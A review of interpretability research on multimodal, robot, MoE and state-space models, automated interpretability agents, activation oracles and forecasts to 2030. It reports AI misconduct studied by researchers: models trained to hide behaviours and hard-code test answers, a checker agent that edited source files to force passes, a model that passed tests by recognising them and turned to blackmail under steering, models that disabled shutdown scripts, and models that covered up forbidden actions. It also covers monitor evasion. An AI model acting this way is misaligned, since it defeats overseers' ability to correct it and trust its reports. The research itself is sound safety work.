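Yang and colleagues judged the results by inspection and ran their interventions only on the replacement model, so someone would have to repeat them in the original Gemma. Computing a graph took 20 minutes on one H100 chip, but collecting examples to interpret about 1,000 features took 20 hours. Many of the visual features were near-duplicates. A cross-layer transcoder might merge them, but training one would take much more compute.

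In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) compared transcoders with SAEs on the same model. With each method, they ranked image patches by their contribution to a word in a caption and removed the top ten. Removing the patches chosen with transcoders affected the word's probability more, even though the two methods reconstructed activations about equally well.

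As a control, Damianos and colleagues asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?" alongside an unrelated photo. Removing the highest-ranked patches had almost no effect, but removing any other patches would also have had little effect if the model was ignoring the photo. The graphs showed few connections between the photo and the answer, which is more informative. They also used the shape of the graphs to predict which answers the model had made up. The AUROC was 0.68 on 150 answers, which is better than guessing but too low for a reliable monitor.

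### The same task from text and from an image

A model may correctly count the bananas in a written list but miscount them in a picture. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) investigates why by comparing the circuits for text and image versions of five tasks in three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components, after a correction for chance overlap. The overlap depended on the position in the prompt:

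| Position | Shared components | Effect of swapping in the other circuit's part |
|---|---|---|
| The list or the image | Almost none | Large loss of faithfulness |
| The question | 12% | Little effect |
| The last token, where the model answers | 38% | Little effect |

The parts that handle the question can therefore do the same job even though they share few components. The difference is in how the model processes the image. An investigator who looked only at the overlap in components would wrongly conclude that the model has two unrelated ways of counting.

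Nikankin and colleagues found that image vectors came to resemble the corresponding text vectors only in later layers, too late for the following tokens to make full use of them. Copying the image's activations from later layers back into earlier ones closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text, without any training. This improvement is good evidence that the late resemblance explains at least part of the gap. The timing also agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that visual and semantic features combine late.

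### Steering a robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) reads camera images and an instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and outputs a robot's movements. OpenVLA outputs the movements as tokens (*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, 2026). Another model, π0.5, has a separate network called an action expert, which attends to the language model's activations and generates a series of movements.

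Bear Häon and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that they could change a robot's speed and direction by altering the model's internal units, both in simulation and on a real arm. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) then trained SAEs on VLA activations in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. Some features represented general movements or meanings, while others matched particular training episodes. Steering with the features changed the robot's behaviour. Fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation, while larger datasets encouraged general features.

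Steering one feature can't show whether a robot is reaching for the soup or for the place where the soup stood during training, because the soup is nearly always in that place. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by recording activations in π0.5's action expert during one task and inserting them at every step of another. In 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot's movements followed the recorded task instead of the current one 99.6% of the time.

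They repeated the test on a real arm and moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres. When they inserted the recorded activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without the activations, it went to the new position.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these activations hold coordinates rather than a general idea of the task. However, they replaced activations in layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer expert. If they counted from zero, those are the last two layers, where activations are very close to the finished movement, so copying them would be expected to replay it. In a more informative test, the language model's activations were edited at the instruction's position. In four of five VLAs, this made the robot choose the right goal without an instruction.

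### Speech

Speech models also lack words at the point where researchers want to interpret them. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper, which transcribes speech, and HuBERT, which learns representations of it. They found features for laughter, whispering and background noises, and over half of the features reappeared when they trained with another random seed. Steering with the features reduced Whisper's false detections of speech by 70%, with almost no increase in transcription errors.

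But to erase a concept, they had to remove 19–27% of the features. So a feature that responds to laughter is probably only a small part of how the model represents laughter.

Acoustic measurements can sometimes replace verbal labels for features. *From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) describes SAEs trained on a model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech. Their features correlated with changes in the sound's spectrum during quiet passages. A doctor can compare this correlation with what is known about the disease, which would be much harder with a label written by a language model.

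### When changing one expert changes the others

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, replacing one expert changes the input to later routers, which may then pick different experts too.

An invented model has two layers, each using one expert. The score is positive if the model ranks "Paris" above "Rome". The first layer normally uses expert A, and the second uses C or D, whichever has the higher router score.

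| | First layer adds | Router scores for C and D | Second layer adds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A: 1.0 | 2.0, 1.9 | C: 2.0 | 3.0 |
| B replaces A | B: 0.8 | 1.9, 2.0 | D: −1.0 | −0.2 |
| B replaces A, second layer must use C | B: 0.8 | 1.9, 2.0 | C: 2.0 | 2.8 |

Replacing A lowers the score by 3.2, but only 0.2 of the fall comes from A's own output. The other 3.0 comes from the switch to D. A researcher who looked only at the total might conclude that A supplies the fact. The total effect is real and helps predict what the model will do, but the last row gives a better idea of what A contributes. A gradient computed in the original model would predict the 0.2 and miss the rest, because it doesn't account for sudden switches.

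*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a Qwen model and a Gemma model that each use eight experts per layer. Holding later expert choices fixed reduced the error of a strong gradient-based predictor about 220-fold in Qwen and 88-fold in Gemma. The interventions still had over 90% of their usual effect on average. Switching therefore matters less in these models than in the example, but it causes nearly all of the prediction error.

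Their own predictor, which estimates the effect of the switches, reduced the error by 60–63% in Qwen and 22–47% in Gemma. It currently takes more computing than running the interventions, so a researcher with a short list of experts would do better to run each intervention twice, once with routing free and once with routing fixed. Researchers who turn off individual neurons, as Goodfire did in its MoE model, need the same check.

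Even with routing fixed, the effect may not come from a single expert. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) applied causal tracing, the method behind ROME, to individual experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in layer 44 restored about half as much as the whole layer. In Mixtral, the selected expert restored less than the other active experts, but the pair the router chose restored more than other pairs. Restoring a whole MoE layer can't show whether the effect is concentrated in one expert or depends on a combination.

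### State-space and diffusion models

A transformer keeps separate activations for every earlier token, so a researcher can patch the one for "France". A state-space model instead compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size:

state: h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

output: y(t) = C(t) h(t)

Here x(t) is the input at token t, and A, B and C determine what the model keeps, adds and reads. The model has no attention weights to show when it uses "France". A researcher can patch the state after that word, but the state also contains all the words before it. To isolate the word's contribution, they have to follow it through every later step. If each step keeps 90% of the contribution, about 12% remains after 20 tokens.

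A diffusion language model typically generates text by filling in masked tokens over several passes. It may fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning, so the next token is no longer the natural thing to explain. Each position also has different activations on every pass, so researchers have to choose which pass to study, as well as which layer and position.

*DifFRACT* (2026) offers one way to deal with this. For FLUX.1, an image diffusion model, it describes transcoders that take the current pass as an extra input. It is unclear whether such methods would work as well for text, and Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

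### What carries over

Probes, patching and sparse dictionaries need only activations, so researchers can use them on almost any network. Their known weaknesses carry over too, including that a probe can detect information the model barely uses. In the vision-language-action models that take instructions, a probe could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when Grant and colleagues told one of these models, π0.5, not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

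Each medium needs its own metrics. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over a series of 50 action tokens before applying an SAE, the reconstruction explained over 95% of the variance, which is good by the usual standard. But the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object and grasping it. An SAE for a robot therefore has to pass a test in which the robot does the task.

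Labels and counterfactual inputs also need rebuilding. Image labels need to be tested against their own near misses, such as a seal for a "sea otter" feature. Rendered scenes are probably the best source of counterfactuals, since a researcher can change the colour of one object and leave the other pixels almost unchanged. Speech synthesis could similarly change one word or one speaker's accent and leave the rest of the audio almost unchanged.

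### The path to 2030

A shared benchmark could present the same facts and tasks as text, images and speech, with counterfactuals rendered as images or synthesised as speech. Nikankin and colleagues' paired tasks are a good start. Researchers also need dictionaries trained on several media together. Yang and colleagues' transcoders explained more variance when trained on mixed data than on text alone, although each was tested on its own kind of data. For MoE models, software should record which experts ran and report the results of every intervention both with routing free to change and with routing held fixed.

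The bottleneck would count as resolved if an independent group tested a frontier-size MoE model that accepts text, images and speech. On 100 concepts fixed in advance:

- features labelled from text would detect the same concept in images and speech at least 80% as often as in text, with no more false alarms on near misses
- replacing a concept's features would change the answer as predicted in at least 70% of cases in each medium
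- the group would correctly predict whether each effect depended mainly on a change of experts in 90% of cases.

No source cited here forecasts this, so the thresholds and odds are the author's inference. Researchers will probably meet the standard by 2030 for common objects and spoken words. Measuring the effect of routing mostly requires extra runs. They probably won't meet the standard for all 100 concepts if the list includes spatial relations or tone of voice, which are harder to label and to change in isolation. Robots will need a separate test on physical hardware, and state-space and diffusion models may need new methods before anyone can set a sensible pass mark.

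## Having AI systems do the interpretability work

The dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example have 6.3 million features to label, and Gao and colleagues trained 16 million on a single layer of GPT-4. If a person needed five minutes per feature, a million features would take about 42 years of full-time work. Circuits take longer. If each took two weeks, one researcher would need 40 years for 1,000 circuits. Language models therefore already write most feature labels, and researchers are starting to have them run the experiments too.

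### Labelling a unit from examples

OpenAI's 2023 test of GPT-2 XL's neurons set the pattern, with GPT-4 writing the labels and token-by-token prediction as the test. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published a method that costs much less. A model still writes each label from passages that activate the feature, but two simpler tests replace the token-by-token predictions:

- Detection. A model reads the label and some new passages, and picks the ones that activate the feature.
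- Fuzzing. Some passages have the activating tokens marked and others have the wrong tokens marked, and a model picks the ones with correct marks.

Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every case but also predicts firing where there is none, while "stop after don't" misses the cases after "won't". Scoring labels by how well they predict the feature's activation on each token can still give the broad label a high score. EleutherAI warns that its own tests have a similar weakness, because they use random counterexamples instead of near misses.

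Labels based only on the strongest examples were too narrow, and including weaker ones helped. For many labels, the new passages a model wrote from the label did not activate the feature. Some features make sense only through their effects. One activated on unrelated function words and punctuation but made the model more likely to output "she" and "her". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* later added a score based on what happens when researchers change the feature.

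### A budget for one million units

At July 2024 prices, writing a million labels with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $3,400, and testing them all on five passages each cost $2,540. Token-by-token scoring would have cost $96,000. EleutherAI's fuller tests used 70 passages per feature. Labelling a million features and testing each this way once would cost about $39,000, or 4 cents a feature. The budget below rounds this up to 5 cents, then assumes that testing by an agent takes ten times the effort.

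Ten times may be too low. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent investigate why models behaved in unexpected ways. Each full investigation cost about $1.90 for the agent, excluding the cost of running the model under study. They investigated behaviours instead of units, so this price is only a guide.

| Work on each unit | Price per unit | One million units | 6.3 million features |
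|---|---|---|---|
| Label and test by prediction | $0.05 (assumed) | $50,000 | $315,000 |
| Test with an agent, ten times the effort | $0.50 (assumed) | $500,000 | $3.2 million |
| Test with an agent at Karvonen and colleagues' price | $1.90 | $1.9 million | $12 million |

Even at the lowest of these prices, labelling the 6.3 million features would cost about 120 times as much as the arithmetic for training their dictionaries, which came to roughly $2,600. A frontier developer could still afford any of the costs in the table. But a million units form about 500 billion pairs, and testing every pair at 50 cents each would cost $250 billion, so an agent would need a good way to choose which pairs to test.

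### Asking a model about activations

A label says what a unit usually means, but an investigator may want to know what the model is representing at one point in a conversation. LatentQA trains a language model to answer such questions from activations. Fazl Barez, who also led the 2026 survey, sets out the training procedure in a research agenda published at Oxford in January 2026 (Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*):

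1. Give the model under study a prompt with a known property, such as an instruction to answer as Harry Potter.
2. Record its activations.
3. Write a question and answer about the property, such as "What persona is the model adopting?" and "Harry Potter".
4. Train a second model to produce the answer from the activations.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) extended this training to a wider range of tasks and to activations from different layers. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, and it receives activations at reserved positions in its prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the oracle's training includes yes-or-no classification and predicting the text before or after an activation.

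In one test in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Researchers gave the oracle the model's activations at the "Assistant" marker in the prompt and asked it for the word. On three tests of secret-keeping, oracles beat every other method that reads a model's internals, and on two of the three they beat every other method tried (*Activation Oracles*). The oracles were trained only on the original model but could still read activations from the fine-tuned versions.

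A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle read the model's reasoning. Suppose the prompt mentions chest pain. The oracle might recover those words from the activation and guess "heart disease" from its own medical knowledge, even if the model never considered heart disease. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this problem, which researchers call text inversion. The paper also reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to disprove, and invented details when the researchers pressed them to be specific.

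Fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found that an oracle trained on a model with an unwanted behaviour became unreliable at detecting that behaviour in other models. This is a problem for safety work because a developer would normally make the oracle from its own model, which may already have the unwanted behaviour.

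### Agents that run experiments

An agent can go further by testing competing explanations. In an example from Barez, a neuron fires on "patient age 72". It might detect old age, medical risk or numbers above 50. The agent should write inputs on which these hypotheses disagree:

| Input | Old age | Medical risk | Number above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 72-year-old | Fires | Silent | Fires |
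| 30-year-old with several illnesses | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Healthy 30-year-old weighing 80 kg | Silent | Silent | Fires |

Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern, so the results can rule out at least two of them. If the neuron doesn't activate on any of the three inputs, it may activate only when old age and high risk occur together, and the agent would write new inputs to test that. Barez's agent would also find the units involved, change them, and check for side effects. Nobody has yet built the full system that the agenda proposes.

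The agent that Karvonen and colleagues built works, but it edits prompts instead of a model's internals. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min", and misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors. A thorough investigation includes 10 to 15 such experiments. They show which part of the prompt matters, but not how the model computes its answer.

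### Whether the tools help

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test whether interpretability tools help an agent predict a model's behaviour. The agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. Some agents could also consult one of three tools: an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in free text.

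None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, the difference in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004 when the number of queries or token positions changed, and every difference was within sampling error. Agents based on models from OpenAI and Google did no better with the tools. All four researchers had worked on the original activation oracles, so they had little reason to want this result.

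The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agents could only read activations, because steering or patching would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't rule out that interventions would help agents.

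Results on planted behaviours are more favourable. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An agent questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the best tools, which had a second model write many varied prompts.

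Tools that read or change a model's internals raised average success on the easier models from 40.2% to 46.9%. For one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, activation oracles raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 14 out of 16, but two of the prompting tools reached 15. On the models trained more strongly against confession, the internal tools lowered average success by about four percentage points.

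The two studies probably differ because planted behaviours leave unusual traces. A model's secret word, for example, may show up in its activations without appearing in the prompt, so an investigator can spot it. In the randomNum case, the parameter names were already in the prompt, and the hard part was working out that they caused the error. Oracles therefore seem better at revealing an unexpected concept than at choosing between explanations.

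Agents also use tools badly. One model in AuditBench had learned to hard-code the answers to programming tests. Its SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, and a stronger model might do better, but Karvonen and colleagues still found no gain with the much stronger Opus 4.8.

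Defenders of these tools often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, then asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that choosing the right hypothesis is often harder than thinking of it.

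### Checking the checker

An agent that produces explanations quickly can also produce many false ones. If it labels a million features and 95% of the labels are correct, 50,000 are wrong. People can estimate the error rate by checking 1,000 labels at random, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. But they still won't know which of the unchecked labels are wrong, and the wrong ones could easily include the label of a rare feature that matters for safety.

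Tests of prediction on new examples, including near misses, also need a baseline. EleutherAI compared its labels' scores with those of random labels. For an oracle, a suitable baseline is a language model given only the text, because its score shows how much the oracle could have guessed from the text alone.

Barez proposes testing agents on artificial cases where researchers know which function a unit computes, then measuring how often an agent finds the right function and predicts the effects of changing it. The cases need to vary, because AuditBench shows that whether a tool helps or hinders can depend on the training method used to plant a behaviour.

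Reproducing a study catches a different kind of error. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe MechEvalAgent, which they built to check interpretability studies by running each study's code. It checks whether the conclusions match the evidence, whether a new run gives the same results, and whether the findings hold for other data or models. A study passes a check only if it passes in three separate runs. They tested MechEvalAgent on 30 studies, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people.

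Some errors were serious. One agent trying to replicate the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John reported that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that such agents repeat conclusions memorized from published papers. Another agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts.

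MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on over 80% of checks. When it couldn't run the code, agreement fell to about 45%. It found 67 of the 87 faults that the experts found, plus 51 others. If all 51 are real, and MechEvalAgent and the experts missed faults independently, both missed about 15 more. The true number could be higher, because people and software are both likely to miss an especially subtle fault. Only one expert checked each study, and the experts had all co-written the paper.

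In early runs, the checker sometimes changed the source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Chenhao Tan, one of its developers, said in a November 2025 talk that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. He added that nobody yet knew how to evaluate a system like MechEvalAgent (Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*). People took an average of 2.2 hours to check one study, so checking 1,000 would take one person just over a year of full-time work.

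Another test is to mix deliberately false explanations with true ones and see which the checker accepts. Good false explanations would fit all the original examples but fail on a new intervention. Confident detail doesn't show that an explanation is true. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak models predict that behaviour but misled strong ones, because many specific claims were wrong. Barez proposes a similar test for people, which measures whether an explanation helps experts find known errors without making them reject correct answers.

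### The path to 2030

AI agents would help most where an experiment can show that an answer is wrong. They could label dictionary features and neurons, write near misses in many languages, repeat a circuit test with several kinds of ablation, and rerun an agent's failed task from different steps. Researchers skip many of these checks today because they take so long.

Using AI systems would help much less where researchers can't test whether an explanation is true. An agent can train 100 dictionaries without showing which one contains the units the model uses. It can also find ten circuits that pass every available test and write a persuasive account of each, but researchers still wouldn't know which accounts were correct.

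Barez suggests treating an explanation as right if a correction based on it fixes the fault. This is a sensible way to judge whether a tool is useful, but, as with ROME's edits, a successful correction doesn't prove that the explanation identified the mechanism.

For a convincing result by 2030, an agent from an independent group would have to correctly explain 80 of 100 faults in frontier-size models and give false explanations for no more than five. Developers would plant half of the faults, using at least three training methods, and the other half would be natural faults whose causes the organisers had established by experiment. An agent limited to prompting should do clearly worse. A separate checker would also have to reject 90% of deliberately false explanations and accept 95% of true ones.

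None of these researchers has forecast such a result, so the thresholds and odds are the author's inference. Agents will very probably do most of the labelling and routine replication by 2030, since they already do much of it at a manageable cost. A reliable checker looks achievable for claims that it can test by running code. Access to a model's internals is much less certain to give agents a clear advantage over good prompting, because the best prompting tools did better even on AuditBench's planted behaviours.

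## Published forecasts and research programmes to 2030

Researchers seldom give dates for what they expect from interpretability, and even less often specify a test. The best-known dates come from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

### The 2027 goal

Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that it would become an "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years (between 2030 and 2035). He meant a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie and the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit.

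Only the bet is a prediction, and Amodei gave no test for either statement. He didn't define "most" or "reliably", and "by 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year. In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) made the bet sound more authoritative than it was by attributing the 5–10 year projection to AI companies while citing only Amodei's essay.

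Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, Anthropic had found about 3% of Sonnet's concepts at most. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, by a critic who had once shared Amodei's view, argues that interpretability is not a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards.

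Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its main aim of understanding models fully by breaking them into parts. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that over the previous year the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

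One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what led to those decisions.

The change is compatible with the 2027 goal, since a tool can detect a problem without explaining the whole model. But public results are still well short of the goal. Even on AuditBench's easier models, agents with internal tools found the planted behaviour in fewer than half of the runs. Anthropic will almost certainly miss the goal if the deadline is the start of 2027. If the deadline is the end of that year, Anthropic has another year but would need much better results than any it has published.

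### The pragmatic case

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. They choose a goal that matters for safety, then a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. They try simple methods such as prompting and probes before more complicated ones, and aim to find out within about two weeks whether an exploratory project is working.

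*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the company's existing alignment tests, its rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering direction for "this is a test", the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features worked no better.

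Nanda and colleagues think complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach because of SAEs' persistent errors, backup pathways and the complexity of agents' long runs. They suspect that a network has some clear structure along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that the field's successes have come from the clear part. In a 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin summarised Nanda as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

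A method can do well on the proxy task and still fail at the real goal. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now". In the Sonnet study, some steering directions that stopped the model from mentioning tests also led it to blackmail someone, while several others did not. A researcher who only counted mentions would have rated them all equally good.

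The team's own study of shutdown shows another limit, because it explained Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour without finding a general remedy. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and it always complied once the researchers clarified this in the prompt. But another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

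### The ambitious case

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after Google DeepMind's essay. He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing software by printing out a few values and guessing what went wrong. A debugger shows far more of what the program is doing, and often reveals that the programmer was wrong about several things. Gao thinks full explanations would help in the same way with questions that a model's behaviour can't settle, such as whether it is scheming. He also expects future AI to be very different from today's models, and argues that someone who knows why a safeguard works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

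Nanda and colleagues worry that research without practical tests drifts. Gao replies that ambitious work has good tests of its own:

- For features, researchers can run the kind of simulation test that Goodfire later used on neurons. If the explanations are right, the model should perform as well as before.
- For circuits, they can use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that the explanation treats as equivalent. Again, the behaviour should survive.

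Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of such tests. Researchers therefore use weaker tests and try to make them gradually stricter.

Gao's evidence of progress is that circuits have become much smaller. The 2022 circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John used over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels, and left out the MLPs. In the sparse models, circuits for behaviours of similar complexity need about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work because OpenAI trained those models to be readable, and Gao accepts that this makes it less direct. He thinks better metrics could lead to an "interpretable GPT-1", a readable counterpart of OpenAI's first GPT, from which researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He gives no dates and concedes that full understanding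 may be impossible.

One reader objected that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If Gao would accept a strong but incomplete argument, the reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. This is a good objection to "full understanding" as a literal goal, but it doesn't weaken the case for stricter tests. The reader still wanted ambitious research to continue.

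Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that training a model on a monitor's warnings may teach it to evade the monitor. This commenter expects deeper explanations to be harder to evade and to help developers fix the cause of a warning. That is plausible, but researchers would need a working example to test it.

Critics have also questioned choosing research by its expected payoff. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises judging interpretability by chosen downstream metrics. A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues agree that open-ended research may produce the most important discoveries, but think the field already does too much of it.

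### What each side would call resolved

The two sides could disagree about whether the same result removes a bottleneck. The table applies their arguments to four of the problems described earlier. The wording is the author's inference, not either side's.

| Bottleneck | Enough for a pragmatic researcher | What an ambitious researcher would want |
|---|---|---|
| Features | They help auditors find faults that simpler tools miss | Activations simulated from the labels leave the model's performance intact |
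| Circuits | They predict which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour | They pass causal scrubbing |
| Fact editing | The consequences follow, even if the method is ordinary training | An account of how the model stores and uses the fact |
| Agents | An investigator finds the decisive step and can prevent the failure | An account of the computation at that step |

A pragmatic researcher might consider fact editing solved years before an ambitious one would. The compute needed to train SAEs could also stop mattering to pragmatic researchers if probes worked well enough for their purposes.

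The disagreement is narrower in practice. Nanda and colleagues would welcome a complicated method that beat simple ones on an important task, and they want ambitious work to continue alongside other approaches. Barez and colleagues list four other research directions, including the study of how mechanisms form during training and the development of models that explain themselves.

### Who is doing the work

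Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved towards near-term uses, while OpenAI has published work with longer-term aims. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the programme "a very ambitious bet" and says that the company's researchers are still a long way from explaining its strongest models. Gao's essay gave his personal view, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to that goal.

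The field is still small. Wiblin says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on pragmatic interpretability. The first figure counts researchers and the second counts full-time equivalents, but they fit Nanda and colleagues' impression that most of the field isn't pragmatic.

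Start-ups have a commercial interest in optimism. In *On optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire says it is confident that people can build the necessary tools and believes they can do so before superintelligent models are widely used. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups and hoped to gain a commercial advantage from the research.

In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. Thezvi's *I Can See Everything* records that some OpenAI employees had greeted that work as a historic advance, while Hindustan Times said it was too early to tell whether the approach would scale to frontier models. An acquisition could give Goodfire more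 computing power and access to frontier models, but it would leave one fewer independent group to check OpenAI's claims.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 2,445 main-track papers at five leading conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, an increase of about 30% a year. At that rate, the conferences would publish about 73,000 in 2030. These totals cover all of AI, and a rising number of papers is weak evidence that anyone has solved a particular problem.

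### The race with more capable models

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, interpretability research could speed up. One of Gao's commenters is counting on AI to do much of that research.

Amodei based his 5–10 year bet on the field's "current trajectory". Suppose the work takes ten years at the 2025 pace. If the field keeps that pace until the end of March 2028, it will have done about three years' worth of the work. To finish the other seven by the end of 2030, it would then have to work about 2.5 times as fast.

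Now suppose that half of the work is checking results, and that this stays at human speed. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the remaining work would take three and a half years and finish in autumn 2031. Faster checking may therefore matter more than faster experiments. (If the work takes only five years, the field would finish in spring 2030 without any help.)

Automated researchers would also speed up the development of new models, which can make existing tools less useful. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest watching reasoning, agents and models that handle several media, among other topics, from 2026 to 2028. Interpretability tools already struggle with all three. Nanda and colleagues consider it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, but they think researchers know too little about what such models will look like to study the problem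 productively yet. If the design arrives suddenly, a team that waits for it will start late. This is a good reason to continue some ambitious research, though its results may not apply to such models either.

Amodei argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that democracies could use part of that time to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He also wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability to examine models before release, but thought it too early for governments to require such examinations.

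### Making a forecast checkable

Most published targets lack something that a judge would need.

| Target | Deadline | What is missing | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: reliably detect most problems | "By 2027" | A list of problems and a pass mark | Public results fall short |
| Amodei: an MRI for AI | 2030–2035 | A test | Too early to judge |
| Lindsey: research that helps with safety | Now to mid-2028 | A measure of the help | Too early to judge |
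| *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*: an interpretable GPT-1 | None | A date and a pass mark | Can't be judged without them |
| Goodfire: tools in time for superintelligence | Before its wide use | A date and a definition of the tools | Can't be judged in advance |

Research agendas are often even vaguer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) recommends work on automated interpretability and on circuits that generalise across models. Both suggestions are sensible, but no result by 2030 could prove them wrong.

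Khanbayov and Kurban offer a better model because they measured how accurate their forecasts were. They used data from 2017 to 2021 to set criteria for spotting research topics about to surge, then tested the criteria on 2023 to 2025. Only 27% of the topics they flagged surged, but that was twice the base rate of 13.5%, and the flagged topics included 63% of all those that surged.

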